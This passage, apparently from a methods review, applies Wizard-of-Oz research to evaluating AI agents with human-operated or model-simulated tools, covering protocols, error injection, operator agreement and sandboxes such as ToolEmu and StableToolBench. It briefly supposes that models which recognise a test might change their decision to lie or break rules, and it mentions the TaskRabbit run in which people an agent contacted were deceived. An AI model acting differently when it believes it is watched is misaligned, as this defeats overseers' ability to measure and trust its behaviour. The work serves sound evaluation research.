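The handbook's solution is to start with loose rules and tighten them over several rounds. Before the first round, the experimenters work out what the wizard needs to know about the subject and write scenarios for the users. A scenario gives the user a goal, such as meeting an aunt who is flying in from Hong Kong, but lets the user decide what to ask and how to word it. In the first round, the wizard understands everything a person would understand, and only the voice is disguised. The experimenters use the recordings to draft a vocabulary, a grammar and a model of how the dialogue should run. In the second round, these drafts limit what the wizard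 may understand and say. Each further round can refine the limits or replace part of the wizard's work with a real component, until the simulation and the specification match.

In principle this can go on for a long time, but according to the handbook, two or three rounds should be enough in practice. That estimate partly reflects tight schedules, since the same chapter says a really impressive dialogue program would probably take many rounds.

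Agreement between the simulation and the specification shows only that the wizard now behaves as specified. Both could still be wrong about what engineers can build or what other users will say. Kelley's procedure is more convincing because it ends by testing a working program with people who had no part in shaping it.

### The dispute over deception

Most of these studies deceived their participants, and Fraser and Gilbert objected to this on ethical grounds. Dahlbäck and colleagues replied that some questions require the deception. They noted that people adapt their language to whoever they think is listening, as children already do at the age of four. People can therefore be expected to talk differently to a computer than to a person, and may, for example, see no need to be polite. Much of this adaptation is outside their conscious control, including how often they use words like "it"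 to refer back to something. So if participants know that a person is answering, asking them to pretend otherwise will not produce the language they would use with a computer.

Dahlbäck and colleagues told every participant about the deception afterwards, explained the reason for it and offered to destroy the data. Nobody criticised them, and the conversations led to some good laughs. They suggest that this may be because nobody had been put in an embarrassing position. Their studies dealt with used cars and package holidays, and it would be risky to assume that participants would be as tolerant in studies of more sensitive subjects.

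A different criticism is that the participants are acting too, since they are not really buying a holiday. Dahlbäck and colleagues think this matters for some behaviour but not all. Someone pretending to book a trip to Greece may not compare the alternatives carefully, because finishing the session matters more to them than finding the best hotel, so researchers who study goals and plans should be cautious. But the pretence is unlikely to change how the person uses pronouns.

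Other researchers got useful results without deception. In *Prototyping an Intelligent Agent through Wizard of Oz* (1992), Maulsby, Greenberg and Mander simulated Turvy, an assistant that users could teach to carry out repetitive editing tasks. The users knew that a person was playing Turvy. The wizard spoke in clipped sentences with a mechanical intonation, and the users soon went along with the fiction. Pettersson and Wik recount that the users spoke more curtly to Turvy than to the researcher beside them and referred to Turvy and the wizard as separate beings.

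This shows that people can treat a wizard as a machine without believing it is one. It doesn't refute Dahlbäck and colleagues, because there was no deceived group for comparison and curtness is easier to fake than a pattern of pronoun use. The listening-typewriter replication compared informed and deceived participants directly, although it measured their opinions instead of their language. Murray and colleagues told half the participants in their first experiment about the human operator and let the others think they were using a machine. The informed group rated the system higher and was more impressed by it. Belief therefore matters for some measurements, and studies that rely on users' ratings need to account for it.

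### Systems that nobody can build

A convincing simulation may still simulate the wrong system. Pettersson and Wik ask what one can learn from conversations with Malhotra's perfect system when nobody is likely to build it. Language models have since made that example outdated, but this took almost half a century, and Malhotra's results would have misled anyone planning a product for 1980.

Dahlbäck and colleagues set no limits on what their wizards could understand. They argued that nobody could be very certain what future systems would be able to do, and that people are bad at consistently playing somebody with limited language skills. They thought researchers who wanted such limits should impose them automatically, for example with a program that blocks user sentences it cannot analyse. They also saw little point in studying existing systems, because people adapt to a system's limitations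 and so reveal little about what they would ideally need.

Maulsby and colleagues had already built a system that learned from demonstrations, and they wrote down formal assumptions about what a program could do before anyone played Turvy, the simulated agent. They thought this kept the simulation close to something they could build and made the wizard's behaviour consistent enough to repeat.

The disagreement is largely about the simulation's purpose. Researchers can use an unlimited wizard to find out what people would ask for if the system had no limits, but to predict how well people will be able to use a particular product, they need to give the wizard that product's limits.

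### When the machine is the subject

In all these studies the person is the subject and the machine is simulated, which is the reverse of an AI agent evaluation.

| | Wizard-of-Oz study | Agent evaluation with a human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A person | A language model acting as an agent |
| What the hidden person imitates | A computer system | A tool, such as a browser |
| Does the real version exist? | Usually not yet | Usually |
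| Main purpose | To design the system | To learn what the agent can or will do |

The most important lesson, that a hidden person is better than a machine at guessing what a user means, applies almost unchanged when the user is an agent typing commands rather than a manager typing questions. The researcher who let GPT-4 upload a screenshot by writing "attach" was generous in much the same way as a wizard who hears every word. The same remedies should therefore apply, particularly letting software impose the tool's limits and deciding in advance how much generosity is acceptable. Agent evaluators also have less excuse for an unlimited operator than Dahlbäck and colleagues had, because if the tool exists, they can find out how it responds to a vague command.

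The circularity mostly disappears when the real tool exists, because evaluators can write the operator's specification by observing it. The problem remains only when the tool does not exist yet, as in the TaskRabbit run. In terms of Kelley's six steps, that run resembles a session from the development phase, in which the experimenter steps in to keep things moving and the developers learn what is missing, but many people read it as the final test. I think Kelley's separation of the two is the most useful habit that agent evaluators could borrow. They can help the agent as much as they like while developing the tool and the prompt, provided that the scores come from later runs without help.

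Kelley also brought in new people for the final test, because the program had been fitted to the phrasing of the first fifteen. Agent evaluations need the same precaution. If developers adjust a simulated tool until one model uses it smoothly, another model may still write something the tool doesn't handle, as happened with "July 15 to 29". More runs of the first model will not reveal this, because they resemble repeated sessions with one person more than sessions with new people.

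Testing a model is much easier than testing a person in one respect. A person who has used a system, or has learned that it was fake, cannot be tested again without that knowledge. Evaluators can restart a model from the same prompt as often as they like, with either the simulated tool or the real one. They can also send the agent's recorded commands to both tools and compare the responses. Gould and Kelley could not make such comparisons because they had no finished product to check their wizards against.

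The illusion is probably harder to maintain with a model than with a person. Kelley found that nobody seriously doubted the computer, even when the experimenter made spelling mistakes, and thought it would take effort to persuade people that there was less to the program than they imagined. Evaluators cannot count on such trust from current models, some of which recognise tests. Slowness matters less. Half of Kelley's final group found CAL too slow, but a model receives only the next observation and does not experience the wait, though a timestamp or an expired page can reveal the delay.

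Dahlbäck and colleagues drew on what psychologists know about people to distinguish behaviour that people can control from behaviour that they cannot. A similar distinction might plausibly apply to models. For example, a model that suspects a test might still format its search commands in the usual way but change its decision to lie or to break a rule. This is a hypothesis, and evaluators would have to test it separately for each kind of behaviour.

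People also pick up the language of the system they are using. Seven of Kelley's participants said they had modelled some of their input on CAL's replies, and Turvy's users learned its language by copying its speech. A language model may well do something similar, because it generates each command from a context that includes all the earlier observations. An operator who writes chatty replies or accepts loose commands early in a run may get looser commands later, which an automatic tool would reject.

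Agent evaluations also raise a different ethical question. Dahlbäck and colleagues owed an explanation to the people they were studying. An agent evaluation may deceive the people the agent contacts, like the TaskRabbit worker, and they may never learn that they took part in an experiment. ARC Evals' later consent rule addresses this problem.

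## How to specify and operate a tool by hand

An operator can easily help an agent without meaning to, for example by carrying out an unclear command, as in the TaskRabbit run. A written protocol prevents much of this by stating, before the run starts, how to handle such cases.

Suppose a team wants to test an agent with a text browser that so far exists only as a design. An operator will carry out the agent's commands in an ordinary browser and send back the pages as text. The team has to decide which commands the operator may accept, what the replies look like, which errors they can contain, how long they take and what the operator may know. It then has to try out these rules and record every time the operator departs from them.

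### The command grammar

A command grammar lists every form that a command may take. The text browser might have five:

- search "words"
- open *address*
- click *link number*
- type *field number* "words"
- back

The team also needs a rule for messages that don't fit the grammar. The simplest is for the operator to return a fixed error message and change nothing. The rule should cover likely near misses, such as a missing quotation mark, two commands in one message, or "click the opening hours link" where the grammar requires a number. If the finished browser will tolerate a missing quotation mark, the operator should too. Without a rule, operators tend to accept any message they understand, which is nearly every message.

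*A Simulation-Based Research Strategy for Designing Complex NL Systems* (Oviatt, Cohen and colleagues, 1993) describes rules for an assistant who secretly interpreted people's speech and handwriting in tasks like renting a car. The assistant returned "???" when the input was inaudible, illegible, ambiguous, inappropriate or missing something essential. If people spoke without first tapping the screen, the assistant did nothing until they noticed. But the researchers also told the assistant to use "???" sparingly, because they wanted people to speak and write naturally. Evaluators who want to know how an agent copes with a strict tool should omit that last instruction. They should also give the operator examples of ambiguous input, since the word "ambiguous" leaves a lot to the operator's judgment.

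When the aim is to score an agent with a specified tool, the operator should refuse uses that nobody planned, even though the same strictness can be a loss in design research. Pettersson and Wik cite a study in which a test user tried to move between pages by using a time axis on the screen. The operator refused, and so missed an unplanned use that could have helped improve the design.

Ideally, a small program checks each command's grammar before the operator sees it. Dahlbäck and colleagues suggested an automatic filter for a similar reason, and a filter for five commands is far easier to write than one for sentences in Swedish.

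### Observations and error messages

The protocol should fix what an observation contains, in what order, and how long it can be. For example, a page might appear as plain text from top to bottom, with numbered links, and stop after 3,000 characters. Without a fixed format, an operator may copy only the part of the page that seems relevant. The agent then no longer has to find the opening hours in a long text or realise that they are further down the page. Observation length also affects how quickly the agent's context fills.

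Observations also have to agree with each other, so the operator needs somewhere to record the tool's state. In one simulation by Dahlbäck and colleagues, where customers could book a trip to the Greek islands, the operator filled in an order form during the conversation and a program generated the confirmation from it. A simulated mailbox or shopping basket needs a similar record, because an operator who relies on memory will eventually contradict an earlier reply.

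The team should write out every error message word for word and say when to use it. If the agent types into a field that does not exist, "Error: no such field" shows only that the command failed. An operator who improvises a message might write that the page has no email field, only a login link, which also reveals what to do next. The list should include failures that are not the agent's fault, such as a page timing out, because an operator with a good internet connection would otherwise rarely have a reason to report them.

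The operator should return exactly one observation for each command. In *Supporting the Wizard*, by Schlögl, Schneider and colleagues, four people operated a simulated adviser on broadband contracts, and sometimes an operator sent two messages in a row without waiting for an answer. In an agent evaluation, the extra message could give the agent information it should have had to request.

### Errors at a set rate

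Suppose the finished browser will fail to load 5% of pages. Human operators are bad at reproducing that rate when they are just asked to return a time-out on about one page in 20.

Jansen and Colombo (2022), in *Wizard of Errors*, had ten design students imitate an image-recognition system that named the ingredients somebody was adding to a bowl. The screen showed the students their target accuracy and their accuracy so far. When the target was 50%, they averaged 59%. When it was 70%, they averaged 69%, but this was their second attempt with the same 12 ingredients.

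The kinds of error were less realistic than the error rate. The students mostly chose mistakes that a person would understand, such as sugar for salt, and almost never an unrelated ingredient. They also made errors in 85% of their answers for coconut oil, compared with 32% for everything else. One student said they had never used coconut oil and were not sure what it looked like. The errors therefore partly reflected what the students found difficult, which may have little to do with where a machine fails.

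An operator simulating a browser would probably return time-outs when a command was careless or when a failure would do little harm. Keeping a running count of errors may hold the total close to the target, but an operator who fell behind would have to make up the errors later, so they still wouldn't occur at random.

It is better to let a program decide when errors occur. *SUEDE* (Klemmer, Sinha and colleagues, 2000) describes a tool for testing designs for telephone services. The operator listens to the caller and clicks on the matching response. At an error rate set by the experimenter, the program overrides the operator's choice, picks one of the other responses at random and informs the operator, who has to know what state the service is now in. For the text browser, a program could give each valid request a 5% chance of a time-out, and not pass the requests that time out to the operator.

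Simulated errors should match real ones in pattern as well as rate. In *A Framework for Dialogue Data Collection with a Simulated ASR Channel*, Stuttle, Williams and Young had a typist transcribe what callers said and a program add speech-recognition errors. They compared two such programs with a real recogniser on enquiries about air travel. The first changed each word independently with a fixed probability, and it destroyed more of the meaning than the real recogniser did at the same rate of wrong words. The second used data on which speech sounds a recogniser confuses, and its results were much closer to the real recogniser's. Stuttle and colleagues suggest the difference may arise because a real recogniser's errors depend on the errors in nearby words.

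Web services can have a similar problem. If 5% of calls time out independently, an agent that retries a failed call once will succeed 95% of the time. But if the real service fails 5% of the time because it goes down for several minutes at a stretch, an immediate retry will usually fail. A simulation with independent time-outs would then make errors easier to recover from than they really are, even though its error rate was correct.

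### Response times and the ARNE workstation

Schlögl, Doherty and Luz (2014), in *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications*, interviewed 20 researchers and designers about their simulations. Delays caused by the operator were the most commonly mentioned difficulty, raised by nine of them.

Dahlbäck and colleagues dealt with delays by building a workstation called ARNE, which they adapted to each system they simulated. ARNE is still a good model for supporting an operator.

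- **Stored answers.** For the travel agency, the operator had menus containing 2,300 rows of text, or about 40 pages. Selecting an island brought up a general description, and going one level deeper brought up a particular hotel.
- **A holding message.** The operator could immediately send "Wait..." to acknowledge the customer's message, then look for the answer.
- **Query templates.** When customers asked about used cars, the operator assembled the database query from menus. This was faster than typing and prevented misspellings, which would have made the query fail.
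- **A log.** The software recorded the conversation with the time of each message.

For a simulated browser, the stored answers would be pages and error messages. ARNE's operator could choose how much detail to give and could edit a stored answer before sending it. This flexibility is useful in a conversation with a customer but would be harmful in a simulated browser, where the operator should not decide how much of a page the agent receives.

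The holding message is usually unnecessary too, because the scaffold can pause until the observation is ready. The agent would see "Wait..." as an observation that the real tool never returns, and might react by trying something else.

Delays still matter when another part of the task has a time limit, such as a login that expires. The team should choose a response time that the operator can almost always meet, say 20 seconds, and have the software hold faster replies until that time has passed. The team also needs a rule for late replies, such as returning the real tool's time-out message.

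Delaying the fast replies prevents the agent from learning anything from the timing. Oviatt and colleagues achieved an average delay of only 0.4 seconds by loading the correct answers in advance, so that the assistant only had to click them. When a participant made a mistake, the assistant had to type it in by hand. In a system like this, an agent that could see reply times might infer from a slow reply that it had made a mistake.

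Pettersson and Wik describe a study in which some actions took over a minute to simulate. The researcher considered evening out the delays, but thought that longer waits would frustrate participants even more. When the participant is a language model, longer waits mainly lengthen the evaluation.

Software that helps the operator can also confuse them. In the first test by Schlögl and colleagues, the program automatically filtered a list of broadband offers during the conversation. The operators could not tell what it was doing and kept trying to set the filters themselves. In a second test, three new operators had to set the filters by hand. All three preferred this, but they sometimes forgot to do it until they needed the list. These tests were very small, but when software tracks a tool's state, a forgotten update seems worse than some confusion, so the program should probably make the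 changes itself and show them to the operator.

### What the operator may see

The operator should receive what the tool would receive. Pettersson and Wik describe a project in which teachers operated a simulated language-training program for pupils, and one teacher began talking to a pupil in too human a way. A few months in, the experimenters stopped the operator from seeing or hearing the test room, leaving only the movements of the pupil's mouse. Stuttle and colleagues' operators could not hear the callers either and saw only the text with the errors in it.

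The operator of the text browser should see only the agent's command and the current page, not the agent's reasoning, the task or the scoring rules. If the agent writes that it wants the library's Sunday hours and then clicks the wrong link, an operator who has read this may be tempted to return the page with the hours instead of the page the link leads to. Many scaffolds keep the reasoning and the command in the same text, so a program has to separate them before the operator sees anything.

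Telling operators to ignore what they know is a much weaker safeguard than withholding the information. One of Jansen and Colombo's students said it would feel odd to pretend not to recognise an ingredient, "because I know what it is". The protocol should withhold as much as possible and tell operators to ignore only what can't be withheld, such as their knowledge of what a typical web page looks like.

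If someone still needs to watch the whole run for safety, it should be a second person who can see everything and stop the run but never writes an observation. The EAGLES handbook describes another way to divide the work, in which one operator handles the messages and another works out the answers. It reports a belief that this makes responses more consistent without slowing them down, but says nobody has properly tested it.

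### Pilot runs

Dahlbäck and colleagues ran about 20 to 40 pilot studies for some of their simulations before they were satisfied. Pilots are useful even for a browser with five commands, because they find gaps that are hard to see on paper. Pettersson and Wik describe 12 groups of students who designed and operated simulated games. Four groups gave the player a "Quit" option but prepared nothing to display when someone chose it. They noticed this as soon as someone from outside the group played.

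Sometimes the gaps in a protocol are too large to fix. Dahlbäck and colleagues had to abandon a tax-advice system because it lacked rules for parts of the subject, and they could not find a task that would reliably keep people away from those parts. An agent is at least as likely to wander into an area the protocol does not cover. After each pilot, the team should add the missing cases, and it should start scoring only when several runs in a row have produced no new ones. If it skips the pilots, the missing cases will turn up in the early scored runs instead, and the operator will be improvising for the agents tested first but following rules for those tested last.

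Pilots also give operators practice. Stuttle and colleagues saw their operators become much more comfortable over three or four conversations. But an operator who performs smoothly isn't necessarily ready. The thesis *Supporting Wizard of Oz experimentation for language technology applications* reports that operators became faster as they adapted to the task, but consistency was harder to achieve and needed extra support.

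### The log

Software should record each command exactly as the agent wrote it, the observation, the time of both, and any error the program injected. The operator is too busy to do this reliably. The software needs testing, since one person interviewed by Schlögl and colleagues lost data because of a logging problem.

The log should also contain every departure from the protocol, such as when the operator accepts an invalid command, sends the wrong page or replies late. The operator can mark these with a single key during the run, but a second person should check the log afterwards, because operators may not notice when they have been lenient with the agent. Without this record, nobody can tell whether an agent recovered from a mistake or the operator corrected it.

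Oviatt and colleagues counted such departures and found an average of one per 20 tasks. They discarded a participant's data if the assistant made a major error, which happened with 6% of participants. Agent evaluators can repeat the run instead, but they should keep the original, because operators are probably most likely to make errors when an agent does something unusual, and the agent may not do it again in the repeat.

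### Consistency and fatigue

Even a careful protocol leaves some room for judgement, so operators' behaviour will vary. Pettersson and Wik distinguish five kinds of consistency, and each can fail differently when the subject is an agent.

| Consistency | What should stay the same | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Within a session | Responses from the first command to the last | The operator tires during a long run |
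| Between sessions | Responses in different runs | The operator learns the task and starts to anticipate commands |
| Of one operator | That person's treatment of every agent | The operator expects more of a famous model |
| Between operators who run separate sessions | The treatment an agent gets from each of them | One operator is stricter than another |
| Between operators who share a session | The treatment an agent gets within one run | The tool becomes stricter when a new operator takes over |

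Training does not ensure that operators behave consistently. Pettersson and Wik cite a study in which operators with the same written procedures and training still interacted with people in different styles. In *Managing Consistency in Wizard of Oz Studies*, Schlögl, Doherty and Luz reanalysed three earlier studies and also found significant variation, which they thought might have affected the participants' experience.

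The most systematic work on the causes is a doctoral thesis by Li (2012), *Improving the Reliability and Validity of Wizard of-Oz Methods*. As Pettersson and Wik summarise it, Li's experiments showed the influence of four factors: the rules for the interaction, the operator's interface, the operator's interpretation of what participants do, and differences between operators. The sample was very small. Pettersson and Wik also think that the tighter control Li calls for suits neither exploratory design work nor the budgets of most projects. Li's approach seems more suitable for an evaluation that produces a score.

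Using a single operator avoids differences between operators but makes the results depend on that person's habits. Dahlbäck and colleagues preferred to use several. A team that does so should assign operators to runs at random and not tell them which model they are dealing with. If one operator handles all the runs of one model and a second handles all the runs of another, the team cannot separate the difference between the models from the difference between the operators.

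Fatigue limits how much one person can do. An experienced operator told Pettersson and Wik that they could manage at most about three sessions a day, each with half an hour to an hour of operating. That operator also had to receive the participants and take notes, which an agent evaluation does not require. Even so, an agent that issues 200 commands will occupy an operator for 67 minutes if each response takes 20 seconds. At three runs a day, a study of 48 runs like the one by ARC Evals would take one person 16 working days. Another team cited by Pettersson and Wik rotated the role because it was demanding. The best time to change operators is between runs, so that nobody takes over a half-finished one.

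Pettersson and Wik's own advice is that researchers who cannot tolerate any variation should use a program instead.

### Measuring agreement between operators

The team can measure some of this variation before the scored runs begin. For example, two operators can independently decide whether to execute each of the same 100 commands from the pilots or return an error.

| | Operator B executes | Operator B returns an error | Total |
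|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A executes | 78 | 8 | 86 |
| Operator A returns an error | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

They agree on 88 commands, which sounds good. But most of the commands are plainly valid, and two people who executed nearly everything without reading it would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two judges, corrects for this:

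κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.88, and pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance if each operator kept the same overall error rate but decided independently of the other. By chance, both would execute a command with probability 0.86 × 0.82 = 0.7052, and both would return an error with probability 0.14 × 0.18 = 0.0252. Adding these gives pₑ = 0.7304, so

κ = (0.88 − 0.7304) / (1 − 0.7304) ≈ 0.55

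The operators achieved only a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. This is much lower than their raw agreement of 88% because most of the raw agreement came from easy commands. The operators agreed on only ten of the 22 commands that at least one of them rejected. Those 22 are the commands on which an operator can be lenient.

Small disagreements also add up over a run. If the operators disagree on 12% of commands and the disagreements are independent, the chance that they disagree at least once in a ten-command run is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. One disagreement can determine whether the agent gets past a login page.

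Operator A executed four more commands than operator B, but this is weak evidence that A is more lenient. If they were equally lenient, the 12 disagreements would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 4 about 39% of the time. An unclear rule is the more likely explanation. The team should review the 12 commands with both operators, rewrite the rule and test it on new commands.

Kappa is imprecise with 100 commands, and a rough 95% interval here runs from 0.3 to 0.8. It also depends on the mix of commands. If each operator had rejected half the commands and the operators had still agreed on 88, kappa would have been 0.76. The team should therefore keep the whole table as well as kappa, and include plenty of doubtful commands in the test.

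A high kappa also doesn't rule out leniency that the operators share. If both accept "click the opening hours link" when the browser would require a number, they agree but are both wrong. To catch this, the team has to check the operators' decisions against the written grammar or, if it exists, the real tool.

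## How to replace the human operator with a program or a language model

The usual reason to replace a human operator with a program or a language model is scale. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on almost 5,000 workplace scenarios with simulated tools. If each scenario needed ten tool calls and a person took 20 seconds to answer each one, the work would take about 278 hours, or 93 days at three hours a day. A program can do this work without tiring or guessing what the agent meant, while a language model does guess but can simulate many tools that nobody has had time to program.

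### Person, script, model or replica

| | Main cost | Repeatability | Commands nobody foresaw | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human operator | Attention during every run | Low, since people differ and tire | Carries out nearly all of them | Guesses what the agent meant, forgets state, replies late |
| Script | Programming each tool once | Exact | Returns an error or crashes | Lacks functions, follows simpler rules than the real tool |
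| Language model | Computing every response | Partial, since sampling and model versions vary | Nearly always returns something plausible | Invents records, loses state, gets errors wrong |
| Replica | Building and maintaining a working copy | High if the evaluator can reset it | Handles whatever the copied functions cover | Has shallow features, lacks bot checks and outages |

The choice between a program and a language model often depends on how each handles commands the designer did not foresee. A program returns an error or crashes, which leaves a trace in the log, but a language model usually returns a normal-looking response, so an evaluator who reads only the scores may never learn that the real tool has no such function.

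A replica makes sense when the agent has to navigate pages, because a script that answers tool calls has no pages to click through. A person is still a good choice to simulate a tool that has been designed but not built, since the early sessions show which commands the tool will need.

Writing scripts for large numbers of tools used to take a lot of work, but language models can now write them. Fang and colleagues sorted more than 30,000 service interfaces into over 1,000 domains, then generated a database for each domain and Python code for the tools that read and change it. During a run, ordinary code handles the agent's tool calls, so a cancelled booking stays cancelled, and the evaluator can compare the final database with the expected one. Fang and colleagues checked some of the results by hand and found them highly consistent with the official code of τ-bench, an established benchmark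 of customer-service tasks. This is encouraging, but τ-bench is itself a simulation, so the comparison doesn't show that the generated tools behave like a real airline's booking system.

Some tools need very little simulation. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) gives agents real files, a restricted shell and a small database, all in a sandbox. Only web requests go to a mock server. Most of the faults are artificial, and each has a rule for what happens when the agent retries. A time-out has a 50% chance of clearing, a missing item stays missing, and a garbled response is garbled in the same way.

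### ToolEmu and the model-run safety sandbox

Building a working imitation of a bank to test whether an agent would misuse it takes a lot of effort. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduces ToolEmu, which avoids this work by using a language model to simulate the tools. The agent's commands therefore never reach a real system. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites ToolEmu as showing that such a sandbox can reveal risky behaviour without any working tools.

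When an agent fails in a model-run sandbox, somebody who knows the real tool has to read the transcript and judge whether that tool could have returned the same observations. An agent might pay the wrong person because the simulated account lists two payees with the same name, which could easily happen at a real bank. Or it might empty the account because the simulated bank skipped a confirmation step that the real one requires. In that case the agent may still have been careless, but the damage came from the simulation. The number of failures that could also have happened with the real tool matters more than the total found in the sandbox.

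An evaluator can also make such a sandbox adversarial by telling the simulating model to invent circumstances in which a careless agent would do harm, such as the two payees. This should turn up more failures per run, which helps when failures are rare. But the failure rate then also depends on the simulating model's instructions, so it is a poor estimate of how often the agent would fail in ordinary use.

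### Stored and simulated responses in StableToolBench

Model-run tools also spread because real services are unstable. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) notes that most tool-use benchmarks simulate their services for this reason. ToolBench is a large benchmark built on services from the online marketplace RapidAPI. When Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested those services in *StableToolBench*, only 44.4% of calls succeeded. They put a virtual server between the agent and the services to handle each call in up to three steps.

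1. The server looks for a stored response to the same call with the same arguments.
2. If it finds none, it calls the real service.
3. If the real service is unavailable, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response. The model receives the service's documentation and up to five stored calls as examples.

The server then stores the new response, so the next agent to make the same call gets the same answer. This makes the benchmark more repeatable, but it also makes an invented response permanent.

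The store held about 165,000 responses in February 2024. Agents whose earlier runs helped fill it found a stored response for about 97% of their calls, while agents built on newer models found one for 76–91%. A version of the store with 92% as many entries had covered only about 35% of either group's calls. The high coverage therefore seems to come from recordings of very similar runs, and an agent that approaches the tasks in a new way would probably get many more simulated responses. Two agents scored on the same benchmark may not have used equally realistic tools.

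Guo and colleagues asked three people to compare real and simulated responses from 70 services. They had trouble telling the two apart and, if anything, found the simulated responses more realistic. In another check, 90% of 50 simulated responses reasonably followed the documentation. Both checks measure plausibility, which Guo and colleagues consider more important than an exact match. They argue that if an agent asks for today's weather, any reasonable temperature is acceptable. This is true when the agent only has to report the temperature, but not when a later step depends on it and a second service gives a different one.

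The same group's later work suggests that plausible responses are not enough. Guo and colleagues ran agents on 158 new tasks with real services, with services simulated by GPT-4o, and with services simulated by MirrorAPI, a small specialised model trained on about 95,000 requests and responses, some of them synthetic. The agents' results with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real services, but results with GPT-4o were significantly worse. A simulated tool can therefore make tasks harder as well as easier. The comparison left out tasks whose real services were not working, so it doesn't show how well MirrorAPI imitates an unreliable service.

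### Simia's reasoning-model simulator

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the real services entirely with a language model. In its system, Simia, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini receives the tools' specifications, the required response format, the history of the run and one sample run, then writes a response to the agent's latest call. At the end, the same model decides whether the agent completed the task.

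In one of their examples, an agent looks up an airline customer, but the sample run contains no such lookup. The simulating model reasons that it can fill in the remaining fields with plausible data, and it produces a complete record with an email address, a date of birth and a credit card. The record becomes part of the history, so later responses can agree with it, but the design doesn't guarantee that they will.

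Simia is designed to train agents, and it does this well. Li and colleagues trained a small model on office tasks, once with simulated tools and once with the benchmark's own tools, then tested both versions on tasks that involved more applications.

| Where the model practised | Tasks with two applications | Tasks with three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Tools simulated by o4-mini | 64.7% | 34.5% |
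| The benchmark's own tools | 60.8% | 28.6% |

They suggest that the simulated tools gave better feedback. In their example, the benchmark's own tool returned a short, fixed failure message, whereas o4-mini's message gave the reason for the failure, which was that the event overlapped with a lunch break. The agent adjusted and eventually succeeded. In an evaluation, that explanation would be a hint, like a human operator's improvised error message, and the agent would get credit for a recovery it might not manage with the real tool. Good training results are therefore weak evidence that a simulator is suitable for testing.

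### ParaAgent's layered simulator

A simulator can use fixed rules and stored responses for some decisions and a language model for the rest. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, built ToolEnv, a simulator with three layers that covers 50,011 tools. First, fixed rules check that the tool exists and that the request has the required parameters in the right form. The rules also inject errors such as network failures and rate limits, and the researchers used an error rate of 5% when generating example runs. If a valid request matches a stored response, the agent gets that response. Otherwise, a version of the open model Qwen3-14B writes one.

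Yue and colleagues trained this model on 241,949 pairs of requests and responses selected from about 747,000. They describe the pairs as coming from the real world, but about 4% come from Simia's data, in which a language model wrote the tool responses. Training a simulator on the output of another simulator risks reproducing the other's faults.

The fixed rules are the part most worth copying. They stop a request that lacks a required parameter before it reaches the language model, which might otherwise answer it. They cannot catch a well-formed request that makes no sense in the current state, such as a request to cancel a booking that the agent has already cancelled.

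The model would miss this too, because its prompt contains the tool's documentation and the current request but no history. Stored responses can make the problem worse, as a short run with a booking tool shows.

1. The agent lists its bookings and sees number 12.
2. It cancels number 12 and receives a confirmation.
3. It lists its bookings again to check. The request is identical to the first one, so the simulator returns the stored list, which still includes number 12.

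A careful agent might now cancel again or report a failure, while an agent that never checked would finish without trouble. The fault therefore penalises checking, which a good evaluation should reward. StableToolBench has the same weakness because it also finds stored responses by the tool and its arguments, but this matters less for services that only retrieve information.

Yue and colleagues used ToolEnv only for training and tested their agent with the benchmarks' own tools. They report no test of how closely ToolEnv matches the real services. An evaluator who uses this design should add a record of the state and run such a test first. Zhang and colleagues use a simpler combination for more than 5,000 tools, replaying recorded responses when available and using a language model to generate the rest.

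### Forgotten state and invented records

The obvious remedy for forgotten state is to give the simulating model a record of it. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, StateGen, which produces training conversations at PayPal. The simulating model receives the current state, such as balances and transactions, before each response, and a second language model updates the state afterwards. The state may contain only facts that were there at the start or that a tool with write permission has created.

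Khedar and colleagues designed this mainly to stop the simulating model from inventing records, which they call the dominant fault of tools simulated with a prompt alone. The model refers to an account that does not exist or makes up a transaction amount, and later responses build on the mistake.

Their main evidence is an average score of 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding invention, over 49,331 conversations. But the language model that gave the scores was asked whether the agent had invented calls, parameters or results. An agent that faithfully repeats a simulated tool's invented record could get full marks, so the score is weak evidence about the simulated tool.

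A language model may also be unreliable at keeping the record. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven leading models the current state and the tool's code, and the models still made many mistakes when a call had to change several values at once. A database avoids this because ordinary code makes the changes. The language model can then write the parts of a response that don't affect the state, such as the wording of a message.

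A badly written scenario can cause the simulating model to invent records. If a customer disputes a charge but the simulated account contains no such charge, the model has to contradict the customer or make the charge up. Before a run begins, StateGen uses a program to check for such problems, for example by confirming that every dispute refers to an existing transaction, and then uses a language model to look for subtler contradictions. The same checks would also help an evaluator who uses a human operator.

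### Wrong errors and impossible requests

GPT-4o received low ratings for imitating failed calls, and Guo and colleagues found that the reasoning model o1-preview scored slightly lower on the same ten-point scale.

| Simulating model | Average rating on calls that had failed with the real service |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1.81 |
| GPT-4o | 2.06 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason first | 3.72 |
| MirrorAPI | 8.28 |

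These ratings suggest that a general-purpose model often carries out requests that the real service would refuse. The model probably has little information about refusals, since documentation tends to describe successful calls. MirrorAPI did better because its training data included about 10,000 failed calls with missing or incorrect parameters. It had not been trained on the services in this test, so it had learned something general about how services reject requests.

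MirrorAPI still has two important gaps. Guo and colleagues did not model connection failures, and they removed recorded responses that disagreed with the service's documentation. Removing them made the training data cleaner, but deployed agents do use services that behave differently from their documentation.

Removing failures can also change which agent looks better. In the 2024 version of StableToolBench, letting a GPT-3.5 agent go back and try another route raised its average success from 46.6% to 63.0%. In the 2025 version, which used a further trained MirrorAPI as the simulator, GPT-4o scored 30.9% when it could backtrack and 32.0% when it couldn't. Guo and colleagues think the advantage shrank because fewer services failed, so there was less to recover from. The agents and the grading model also changed between the two versions, so these results only suggest that fewer failures made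 the difference.

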